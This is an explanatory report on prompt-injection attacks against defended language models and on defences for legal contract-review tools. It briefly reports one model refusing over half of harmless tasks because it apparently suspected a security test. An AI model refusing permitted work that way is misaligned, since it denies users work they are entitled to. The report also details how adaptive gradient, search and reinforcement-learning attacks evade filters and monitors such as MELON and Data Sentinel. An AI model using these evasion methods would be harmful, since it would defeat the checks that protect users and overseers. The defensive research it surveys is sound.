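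GCG often gets stuck when it starts from meaningless filler against a model that already resists attack. Yang and colleagues gave it a better start by using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during defensive training. They attacked an early checkpoint, where the defence was still weak, then used the resulting suffix to start the attack on the next checkpoint, and continued until they reached the finished model. The table shows success rates on the same 50 tasks. The middle column is for ordinary GCG run for as many steps as the checkpoint attack.

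| Defence and model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, same number of steps | Checkpoint attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ, Qwen2-1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign, Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

The extra steps alone made little difference against SecAlign, so most of the gain came from the better starting points. Almost half of the successful attacks on SecAlign's Llama model needed fewer than 1,000 steps in total, or less than an hour.

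Outsiders don't normally have a developer's checkpoints, and Yang and colleagues intended the method as a test for developers to run before release. But when they approximated the checkpoints by blending the weights of the undefended and defended models, the attack still succeeded on 18 of 20 tasks. Anyone can blend the weights this way if both models are public.

Developers can train a model on the successful suffixes. In a small trial on 20 tasks, this cut the success rate of a new checkpoint attack from 100% to 50%. The training and the test used the same planted instruction, so the improvement might be smaller for other instructions.

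Pandya and colleagues found another way to improve GCG's starting point. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much weight a language model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. Their attack first searches for text that directs the model's attention to the planted instruction, then runs ordinary GCG from that text. With 20 added tokens, it succeeded on 20% of tasks against SecAlign's Llama model and 75% against its Mistral model. With 35 tokens, the rates were 72.5% and 82.5%.

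Ordinary GCG also improved with more tokens, from 12.5% to 45% on Llama. A defence tested only against 20-token attacks can therefore look stronger than it is, and a contract has plenty of room for 35 tokens. These figures cover 40 of the 50 chosen tasks, because the researchers' hardware could not handle the other ten. The memory the attack needs for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so the attack would be much harder to run on a long contract.

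### Tests that ask for ordinary answers

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, planted whole tasks, which are a less artificial goal than printing an odd word. They used two sets of tasks. One covered seven language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation, and the other used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The table shows how well the defended Llama-3-8B-Instruct models performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. For tasks with a single correct answer, a score of 0.80 means the attacker got the intended answer 80% of the time.

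| Attack | StruQ, language tasks | StruQ, multiple choice | SecAlign, language tasks | SecAlign, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Standard GCG | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| GCG adapted to the defence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

The adapted version imitated the reserved delimiters with similar tokens that the software doesn't delete. The researchers ran GCG on only 50 language tasks and 25 multiple-choice questions, so the exact scores are uncertain.

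Some handwritten attacks on multiple-choice questions may have succeeded by accident. An attack counts as successful whenever the model's answer matches the answer to the planted question. Without an attack, SecAlign's model answered only 34% of the user's questions correctly. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would match the planted answer about 22% of the time while ignoring the attack. The handwritten score of 0.14 could therefore occur even if the model never obeyed a planted instruction. The GCG scores are much too high to explain this way.

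Jia and colleagues also found that both defences made the model worse at ordinary tasks, which the SecAlign paper had denied. On the language tasks, the undefended model scored 0.65, the StruQ model 0.54 and the SecAlign model 0.48. The SecAlign paper had compared the models' answers with those of an old and much weaker OpenAI model, which makes a decline hard to see. In a direct comparison with the undefended Llama, SecAlign's answers won 36% of the time and StruQ's 22%, where 50% would mean equal quality.

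A filter in front of the model may not stop these searches either. Jia and colleagues adapted GCG to evade a filter called Attention Tracker and control the model behind it at the same time. When they optimised only the text before the planted instruction, 66% of attacks on language tasks and all of those on multiple choice got past the filter. Every attack that got past it also produced the attacker's answer. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the attacker had full access to both the model and the filter.

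### Search methods designed by AI agents

Until recently, finding a better search method took a skilled researcher. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that did this work, starting from the code and results of 33 published methods. The agents wrote new search programs, tested them within a fixed computing budget, and used the results to write the next version. They did not write the attack strings themselves.

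The best-known run used Claude Opus 4.6 and lasted 100 experiments. Its programs had to make three small open models produce random sequences of ten tokens. The task was unrelated to prompt injection, and none of the models had defensive training. The researchers then used the programs to attack Meta-SecAlign on 50 tasks that the agents had not worked on. The goal was again to make the model produce one fixed word, using a 20-token suffix and full access to the weights.

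The best programs written by Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, each succeeded on all 50 tasks against the 70B model. The best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time, even after the researchers tuned its settings with standard software. Against the 8B model, Kimi's program succeeded 92% of the time and Opus's 84%.

The earlier method reached 82% after tuning, which is also well above the 47.1% that GCG achieved in Meta-SecAlign's own paper. A developer who runs one attack with its default settings can therefore greatly overestimate how well a defence works. *Claudini* proposes that every new defence should survive this kind of automated search before anyone believes its results.

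The agents mostly recombined published ideas and adjusted settings, and they did much worse without the library of earlier methods. These limits do little to protect defenders, because the library is public and the researchers have released the new programs. A strong gradient attack therefore takes less expertise than before, but the attacker still needs the model's weights.

### From one fixed word to a contract

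Contract tools often extract short values, such as "true" or "false" for whether an agreement renews automatically. Forcing a wrong value resembles forcing a fixed word, so these attacks might also work on contract extraction. This is an inference, because none of the experiments on StruQ, SecAlign or Meta-SecAlign described here used a contract. MMLU includes some law questions, but Jia and colleagues did not report results for them separately.

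A wrong value could even be an easier target than an unrelated word. If a model gives the correct answer "true" a probability of 95% and "false" 5%, an attacker targeting "false" starts with a loss of 3.0. An unrelated word might have a probability of one in a million, for a starting loss of 13.8.

The multiple-choice results are the closest measured comparison, because they also involve forcing a short, plausible answer. Language models that grade or compare other models' answers are similar too, because they return a brief verdict. Jia and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Shi and colleagues that uses optimised text to influence a model of this kind. The suffix search in *FlipJev* also targets models that return a decision.

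Any test on contracts would need a control that replaces the optimised suffix with random tokens, because any gibberish in the middle of a clause might change a model's answer. When only two answers are possible, a model answering at random would give the attacker's answer about half the time. The effect of the optimisation would be the difference between the success rates of the optimised and random suffixes.

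A real contract is also harder to attack than these short tasks, because each pass over a longer text takes more computation. *Claudini* allowed each attack on the 70B model 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so that budget covers about seven million tokens. This is enough for only about 1,100 full passes over the median contract in the study by Heimann and colleagues, which has 13 pieces of up to 512 tokens, or about 6,600 tokens. An attacker could reduce the computation by reusing the calculations for text before the planted passage, and could use a far larger budget if the deal were valuable.

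The counterparty also doesn't know exactly what the lawyer will ask. Yang and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to know by searching for one suffix that worked on ten tasks at once, then trying it on others. Against SecAlign's Llama model, the suffix from the checkpoint attack worked on 75.3% of 198 new tasks from the same collection and 40.0% of 500 tasks from a different one. Ordinary GCG found no suffix that worked on any of them. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the exact question, although the tests all used the same software template.

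Longer universal suffixes did worse. Success on the 198 new tasks fell from 75.3% with 20 tokens to 45.5% with 30, probably because the longer suffix fitted the original ten tasks too closely. The attention-based attack showed that extra tokens can help an attacker who knows the question, but they may not help one who has to guess it.

The defended models in these experiments also answer immediately, whereas many current models reason at length first. Chen and colleagues defended one newer model that can reason, Qwen3.6-27B, but switched off its reasoning for training and testing. They write that reasoning models need a different kind of training, and point to newer work from their group that attempts it. Reasoning might give a model a chance to notice the planted text, or give the attacker more output to influence.

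### Do the attacks carry over to closed models?

An attacker targeting a closed model has to rely on transfer from an open one. Yang and colleagues tested transfer only between open models. They built a universal suffix on a SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B and used it unchanged on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which is based on the slightly newer Llama-3.1. It worked 63.9% of the time. A suffix from ordinary GCG never worked, and neither did suffixes built on Mistral or Qwen models. Transfer therefore seems to depend on the two models being closely related, which fits Meade and colleagues' finding that triggers built for one model often fail on another.

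These results don't show that an optimised suffix would work on a closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Chen and colleagues tested commercial models, but only with attacks that don't use gradients. These models might resist such a suffix because they differ from every open model, or because they have private defences that outsiders can't examine.

Hiding a model's weights doesn't rule out an optimised attack. Pandya and colleagues describe several methods that estimate the loss from a closed model's output probabilities. They also cite earlier work in which some of the same researchers attacked proprietary models through the interface customers use to fine-tune them. A provider can make both routes harder by withholding probabilities and limiting what customers learn during fine-tuning.

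A firm that runs an open model on its own computers to keep client papers confidential is more exposed to this kind of attack. The weights of Meta-SecAlign and the Llama models it comes from are public. An opponent who learns which family the firm's model belongs to could prepare a suffix in private, without sending queries that the firm might notice, and would then need only one chance to put it in a draft.

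## Do the defences hold against attackers who adapt?

Most of the published defences that researchers tested failed when the attacker could revise the text, including several that had stopped almost every attack on a fixed list. Most published tests use such a list, but an opponent can try many versions in private and send only the one that works. The newest commercial models resist much better, but the figures come mainly from the companies that make them, and none cover contracts or court filings.

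### Why a fixed test set overstates security

Suppose a filter catches 90% of the attacks on a standard list, and the model behind it ignores 90% of the rest. An attacker who picks from the list at random will succeed 1% of the time. An attacker who can test both layers will look for the 1% that work and use only those. If fewer attacks work, the search takes longer, but the attack it finds will still succeed.

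Developers also tend to train on attacks like the ones they test on, which can make a defence look better than it is. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained a small open model to resist fixed attack templates while using software tools. One training method cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 13.1% to 5.0%, but against an attacker that revised its text, the rate fell only from 41.3% to 31.0%. A second method did almost as well on the fixed attacks, at 6.2%, but barely helped against the adaptive attacker, which still succeeded 39.8% of the time.

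### How a filter changes the attacker's problem

Without a filter, the attacker looks for the text that best controls the model. A filter adds a second condition, which the attacker can build into the same search:

minimise over *x*: *L*(*x*) + λ × *s*(*x*)

Here *L*(*x*) is the task loss, which is low when the model is likely to give the attacker's answer. *s*(*x*) is the filter's suspicion score, and λ is the weight the attacker gives that score.

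Suppose one text has a task loss of 0.2 and a filter score of 0.9, and another has a task loss of 0.5 and a filter score of 0.1. Without a filter, the attacker prefers the first because its task loss is lower. Adding the filter score with a weight of λ = 1 gives totals of 1.1 and 0.6, so the attacker switches to the second. The filter has forced the attacker to use a slightly weaker text, but it blocks the attack only if no text can both achieve the attacker's goal and pass the filter.

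Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested adaptive attacks on two AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One of ProtectAI's filters caught 61% of their plain injections. After they optimised the text against both the filter and the agent, it caught 1% on one agent and 10% on the other. A language model prompted to act as a filter caught 34% of the plain injections and none of the optimised ones. This type of filter did best on contracts, but the model in this test was much smaller and older.

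The researchers tested eight defences, including warnings in the prompt, rewriting the outside text and extra training. Every one failed more than half the time against an attack designed for it. The agent built on Llama had obeyed only 9% of plain injections when it had no defence, so adaptive attacks on the defended agent succeeded far more often than plain attacks on the undefended one.

These attacks required access to the weights of both the agent and the filter, and the models had only seven or eight billion parameters. The optimised text controlled only the agent's first action, and it gave little help with the second step that some attacks needed to send stolen data out. Zhan and colleagues tested each defence separately and note that combinations might be stronger.

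Munirathinam provides a little evidence on combining detectors. A detector that compares text with known attacks caught 19 of 20 injections, but none after the attacker adapted to it. In a separate test, a full set of detectors caught all 20 texts that had evaded one detector in the set. But nobody had tuned those texts to evade the full set, so the result shows only that other detectors can catch text that evades one of them.

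### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The broadest adaptive test is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. All their attacks repeat the same cycle: propose some texts, score them, keep the best, and use those to propose more. The four kinds of attacker differ in how they do this:

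- The gradient attacker uses GCG to choose token swaps.
- The reinforcement learning attacker is a language model that gets feedback on each attempt and adjusts its own weights to score higher.
- The search attacker asks a language model to rewrite the best earlier attempts, while a second model grades the results from 1 to 10. Its own weights don't change.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

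The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence. The table shows results for the search attack on 80 agent tasks from AgentDojo. The attacker could make up to 800 queries per task, and the success rate is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt worked. The static attack was AgentDojo's standard injection.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
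| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| ProtectAI filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The gap between the two kinds of test is clearest for GPT-5 Mini. The static attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, but the search attack succeeded on 47% to 81% of tasks. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would have raised those rates.

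**Prompt-based defences.** Spotlighting marks or transforms text to help the model distinguish trusted instructions from outside material. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Both add little overhead and barely affected Gemini's ordinary work, but they gave it almost no protection. With Spotlighting and Meta-SecAlign combined, the static attack worked only 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded on 99% of tasks.

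The search attack beat Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, on 96% of tasks when Spotlighting wasn't used. Half of those successes took 37 queries or fewer. The attack used readable text and didn't need the model's weights, so keeping the weights secret would not have been enough to protect the model. The reinforcement learning attack beat StruQ, another defence that relies on training, in every case tried.

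The search attack beat three of the four filters on at least 90% of tasks with Gemini. It beat PIGuard on 71%, but with PIGuard the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage at a threshold firms could accept. They also report beating several filters used together, but give no separate rates for combinations.

Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat while it processes the document. If the model fails to repeat the word, the software treats the model as hijacked by the document. The reinforcement learning attacker found text that redefined the task without stopping the model from repeating the word, and the main model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy. This is worrying for contract review because legitimate contracts routinely redefine words.

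MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the document probably caused it. On a Llama model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when it used no knowledge of how MELON works and 95% of the time when it used that knowledge. MELON compares actions such as sending an email, so it would probably miss a planted clause that only made a contract summary wrong.

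### What the human contest adds

The search attack succeeded on 69% of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both it and the contestants tried. At least one contestant succeeded on every combination, but this compares one automated run with many people. Three contestants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Most entries failed. Against GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, at most 2.4% of entries succeeded in any challenge, and some rates round to zero. Nasr and colleagues still report that every challenge was beaten at least once, because a defence that stops nearly every attempt can still be certain to fail if enough people keep trying.

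Entries sometimes succeeded more often against a defended model than an undefended one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of entries succeeded against Spotlighting and 28.8% succeeded without it. The participants and their effort varied between challenges, so the difference doesn't show that Spotlighting makes a model weaker, and the success rate per entry is a poor way to rank defences.

### Are gradients still the weaker tool?

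Nasr and colleagues judged gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable because the number of possible token sequences is vast and a small change in wording can change a model's behaviour unpredictably. They generally recommended searching over whole texts instead. But their experiments barely test this judgement. They used GCG against only one of the twelve defences, RPO, a prompt meant to stop users from getting harmful answers. GCG succeeded against RPO 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning.

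In later work, the white-box audits and the AI-designed searches in *Claudini* show that gradient methods can now reliably force a defended open model to produce a fixed output.

The case for using a language model as the attacker, instead of gradient methods, is stronger for closed models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: gradient methods often need white-box access, require many queries, and transfer poorly to new models or settings. Text-level search also produces readable clauses, which a lawyer is less likely to notice.

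### Training against an attacker that adapts

Training on a fixed list of attacks may teach a model to resist only those attacks. CoER instead trains an attacking model and a defending model together, so the attacker keeps learning as the defender improves. The defender earns 1 point for finishing the user's task safely, loses 0.2 for resisting the attack but failing the task, and loses 1 if the attack succeeds, so a model that refuses everything scores badly. Each model also faces saved earlier versions of its opponent, so that the defender stays able to resist old attacks.

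This joint training cut the adaptive attack success rate from 41.3% to 25.8%. Zhang and colleagues then used the trained attackers against two larger models, kept only the runs in which those models finished the task safely, and trained the defender to imitate those runs. The attack success rate fell to 0.2%, or about three of 1,187 cases. The share of tasks completed safely under attack rose from 39.6% to 76.2%, and performance without attacks didn't fall.

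So most of the gain came from copying stronger models, although the adaptive attackers helped produce the examples. In the main test, the attacker could revise its text within a task, but its weights were frozen, so it couldn't learn from one task to the next. The reinforcement learning attacker in the twelve-defence study could. The 0.2% result is much stronger evidence than a static test would give, but a new attacker trained against the finished model might succeed more often.

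OpenAI has done something similar on a far larger scale with GPT-Red, a language model trained to find prompt injections by playing against many defending models at once. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. In scenarios from a public contest, GPT-Red found more working attacks on GPT-5.1 than the human contestants had.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In the same contest scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model less than 4% of the time, even though the test left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products. Resistance to text that imitates the model's own reasoning, a difficult class of direct injection, rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9%.

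The paper also reports less reassuring results, and the researchers write that "robustness remains far from solved". GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time on the strongest attacks and on kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training. Grading errors explain some of the failures, but probably not all. OpenAI built the attacker, the defender and most of the tests, and it trained GPT-Red only against models up to GPT-5.5.

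### What the latest system cards report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a June 2026 report on the models' abilities and risks, describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to earlier models at resisting attacks on agents. It also reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

Digital Applied (2026), in a summary of that card for engineers, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injections in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic played this down in the card. Both accounts may be right, because a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse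 on another.

A review of the next card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, notes that resistance to indirect injection has since improved. Anthropic has already replaced that version, announcing the new one in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). No comparable injection rates are known for Fable 5.2 or for the latest models from OpenAI and Google. The Gemini figures above are for a 2025 model and may be a poor guide to Google's current one.

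Older figures show that repeated attempts can make an injection much more likely to succeed. According to VentureBeat's account of the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same account reports that injections never worked in a restricted coding setting, even after 200 attempts. Reading a contract differs from both tasks, so neither result shows how well the model would resist a planted clause.

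### How risk grows with attempts

An attacker's chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the success rate per attempt. This is the same formula used for false alarms across the pieces of a contract.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 86.6% |
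| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

An attack with a 1% success rate has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries. The same arithmetic applies to a court that receives one planted instruction from each of 100 litigants.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would give a 98% chance of success within 20 tries, but attacks on Opus 4.6 still failed in about a fifth of cases after 200 tries. Some scenarios are evidently much harder to attack than others. At the extreme, a 1% average could mean that an attack always works on one contract in 100 and never on the rest, so repeating it on the same contract would not help.

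An attacker who learns from failed attempts can also do better than the formula predicts. If many firms use the same product, a text that works against one firm may work against all of them, so their defences could fail at the same time.

### A litigant who files once

Attackers in the adaptive tests had far more help than a litigant gets. Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their search attack received the agent's output and the filter's score after every attempt. A litigant who files a document may never learn whether any software processed it.

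Detection also limits how many times an attacker can try. Suppose each filing has a 1% chance of misleading the court's software and a 20% chance of being noticed, after which a judge stops the litigant from trying again. Even if the litigant planned unlimited filings, the chance of ever succeeding would be 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%.

Attackers can remove much of this protection by rehearsing. They can download a public filter, pay for a commercial model, write a question that a user is likely to ask, and test drafts until one works, without anyone else seeing the failures. With Gemini 2.5 Pro behind Prompt Guard, half of the successful searches needed 21 queries or fewer. A person could send that many by hand in an afternoon, but might need more than the automated search did.

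Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI carried out an attack of this kind on a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in their office. They gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on, and the attacks it developed then worked on the real agent. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

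A litigant's rehearsal would usually be less accurate, because the real tool may use another model, a hidden prompt, an unknown filter or a different way of splitting documents. Attacks produced by an early version of GPT-Red often failed when the researchers reused them on models other than the intended target. The chance that a rehearsed filing succeeds therefore probably lies between the static and adaptive rates, which are zero and 81% for GPT-5 Mini.

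A more useful legal test would have a team develop planted clauses using only public filters and ordinary subscriptions, then submit each clause once to a contract reviewer the team had never used. This would measure the risk from a well-prepared outsider, which neither kind of existing test does.

Filters are still useful because most attackers don't prepare this carefully. The known court cases involved white text and blunt commands, which simple checks can catch. Nasr and colleagues likewise describe filters as useful against unsophisticated attacks. PIGuard also raised the median number of queries their search needed for a successful attack on Gemini from 13 to 46. A firm can reasonably use a filter to stop careless attackers and slow down careful ones, as long as it doesn't assume that a document that passes is safe.

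## What still protects a legal user when the model is fooled?

A well-prepared attacker can sometimes get past both the filter and the model's training, so the software around the model has to limit the damage. A misled model can either take an unauthorised action, such as emailing a client's file to a stranger, or give a wrong answer, such as a summary that leaves out a penalty clause. Ordinary software can block most unauthorised actions even when the model is completely fooled. It can do much less about wrong answers, because a model reviewing a contract has to let the contract's text affect its answers.

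### Limiting what the model can do

The simplest safeguard is to leave out abilities that the tool doesn't need. A tool that only answers questions about an uploaded contract can work without email, web access or other clients' files, and an instruction to send data out will have no effect. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), passes on a rule for choosing which abilities to remove: while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. For example, a supplier can't search a law firm's files, so the firm's model shouldn't be able to search them while it processes the supplier's draft.

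This rule is too strict for an agent that has to read outside text and then act on it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs for such agents. One of the simplest designs sets the list of actions before the model reads anything untrusted. If the plan is to read today's calendar and email it to a named manager, a planted calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

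### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), extends this idea. It uses two language models and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program step by step. Suppose a lawyer asks it to summarise a supplier's draft and email the summary to a colleague, Maria.

1. The privileged model receives the lawyer's request and a description of the available tools, but not the draft. It writes a short program that opens the draft, gets a summary and emails it to Maria.
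2. The interpreter runs the program and opens the draft.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, processes the draft and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter stores the summary without showing it to the privileged model. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that checks the tags and allows or denies the action.

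An instruction in the draft to copy the email to a stranger may fool the quarantined model, but the model can only return text. The program has no step that sends anything to a stranger.

CaMeL's policies can protect a lawyer who asks it to send comments to the address given in a draft. The program has to take that address from untrusted text, where an attacker could have planted a different one. In the version of CaMeL that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) analyses mathematically, the address stays marked as untrusted after the quarantined model extracts it, so a policy can refuse to send confidential material there.

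Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) discuss a gap in this tracking in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* The interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. They also found that protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents give each other work. One agent can paste untrusted text into its instructions to the next, which then treats the text as a request from its user. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels.

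The researchers tested the fix on 949 attack cases with each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels. Most of the improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 but none succeeded against GPT-5.5, so the test can't show how much protection CaMeL adds to a newer model. They warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed against GPT-5.5.

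### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a test of tool-using agents, with comparable task performance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts CaMeL's task completion rate at 67%.

AgentDojo suits CaMeL because an agent can plan most of the benchmark's tasks in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six of its 97 tasks that require a change of plan partway through. The paper introduces 60 tasks that all require one. With CaMeL, none of the four models in the main results completed any of these tasks, and no attack succeeded. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of the attacks succeeded. With DRIFT, a defence that allows some changes to the plan, GPT-4o completed 30% of the tasks, and 0.8% of the attacks succeeded.

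Some legal tasks fit a fixed plan, such as summarising a draft and sending it to a named colleague. But when an agent has to go through a disclosure set and follow up anything odd, its next step depends on what the documents contain.

In tests with GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models lose less from CaMeL's restrictions. The Fable 5 result is hard to interpret because the model refused more than half of the harmless tasks. They suspect it recognised the set-up as a security test.

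CaMeL can also be slow. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) measured CaMeL's running-time overhead at 12.95× on a subset of tasks, compared with 1.63× for its own design. ToolFence lets the agent work normally but checks each proposed action against permissions derived from the user's request. The check covers details such as the recipient, so an attacker can't redirect an expected email by changing only the address. If the agent needs a step that the permissions don't cover, a separate model can approve it. This avoids CaMeL's rigid plans but gives an attacker another model to try to fool.

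### Checking output with ordinary code

Code can also check the model's output. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a login token, into a model's standing instructions and built an automated attacker to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round, learned from the responses and continued for up to 500 rounds. The researchers tested nine configurations, from no defence to every defence combined.

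Every defence that screened the attacker's messages or relied on the model to protect the secrets failed within 300 rounds when used alone. Written security rules lasted 49 rounds, or 277 when they were repeated at both ends of the prompt. Only two configurations had no leaks, and both included an output filter that blocked any response containing text from the standing instructions. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 it describes would total 30,000.

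The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the scoring both searched for exact text. The researchers, most of whom work for the security-testing company Swept AI, acknowledge that a response that paraphrased or encoded a secret would have passed the filter and been counted as no leak. When they removed the filter from the combined defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but all scored too low to have revealed a secret.

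The result still shows why some outputs are easier to protect than others. The filter had a short list of forbidden strings, and no clever wording can stop a text search from finding a match. There is no such list of wrong legal conclusions, because "This contract has no liability cap" is correct for one contract and a costly mistake for another.

In a legal tool, code can check that an answer has a permitted format and doesn't name another client. It can also remove links and active content, such as the fake login page in Vincent AI. But a false "no" in the permitted format would pass all these checks.

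### Why isolation doesn't prevent wrong answers

CaMeL's quarantined model has to process the contract to answer a question about it, so text planted in it can make the model return "no" instead of "yes", and neither answer breaks a policy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same limit in résumé screening, where an isolated model can't take over the system but can still overstate a candidate's years of experience.

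Noninterference, a strict form of isolation, requires that changing the untrusted input never changes the output. *The LLMbda Calculus* proves a noninterference theorem. An AI contract reviewer can't meet that standard, because its answer has to change when the contract does.

A wrong answer can also lead to a wrong action. Suppose a program sends contracts with service-level commitments to a specialist and files the rest as routine. Planted text can't add a third option, but it can get a contract meant for the specialist filed as routine. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and their design permits it. Tallam and Miller point out that a summary could also repeat a planted instruction to forward a file, and the person reading it might comply. Removing the tool's email access wouldn't prevent that.

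Isolation can at least stop text planted in one place from affecting the model's results for another. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest processing each résumé separately, so that one candidate can't lower another's score. A contract tool could similarly ask about each clause separately and answer "yes" if any clause contains a service-level commitment. An instruction planted in clause 31 then couldn't hide a commitment in clause 14. But like other methods that split up a contract, this would miss commitments spread over several clauses, and each extra question adds a chance of a false "yes".

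### Checking the cited passage

Heimann and colleagues suggest checking each extracted answer against the text it cites. This requires the tool to return a quotation and its location with every answer. Code can confirm that the quotation appears word for word in the contract, which catches invented clauses. A person or a second model then judges whether the quoted words support the answer.

Checking the cited clause works best against a false "yes", because the tool has to produce a clause that supports its answer. A false "no" is harder to check because no single passage proves that something is absent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar problem with software that recommends products based on customer reviews. Citations can support the recommendation but may not explain why the software left out a competitor.

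An attacker can also control the citation. One planted clause in the contract study contains an instruction for automated reviewers to cite only that clause on service levels. A tool that follows it will return a real quotation from the contract, which passes the word-for-word check.

A plain text search would help with both problems. The review question in the contract study mentions uptime guarantees, response times and availability, so software could search for these terms and show the lawyer every match whenever the model answers "no". Planted text can't change how the search works, although it could bury the real clause under irrelevant matches. The search would also miss a commitment in unusual wording.

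### Getting a second reading

A firm could also ask a second model the same question and alert a lawyer if the answers differ. The benefit depends on how often the same text fools both:

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

If two models are each wrong on 10% of attacked contracts and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1%. If the second model is wrong on 80% of the contracts that fool the first, both will be wrong on 8%, so the second reading adds very little protection.

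Using the same model to do a task and check it makes shared errors more likely. In *PlanFlip* (2026), one model planned a task, carried it out and checked the plan. Attacks on the plan also misled the checker, which reported that the plan still matched the user's goal. The tasks covered subjects such as finance and travel, not law.

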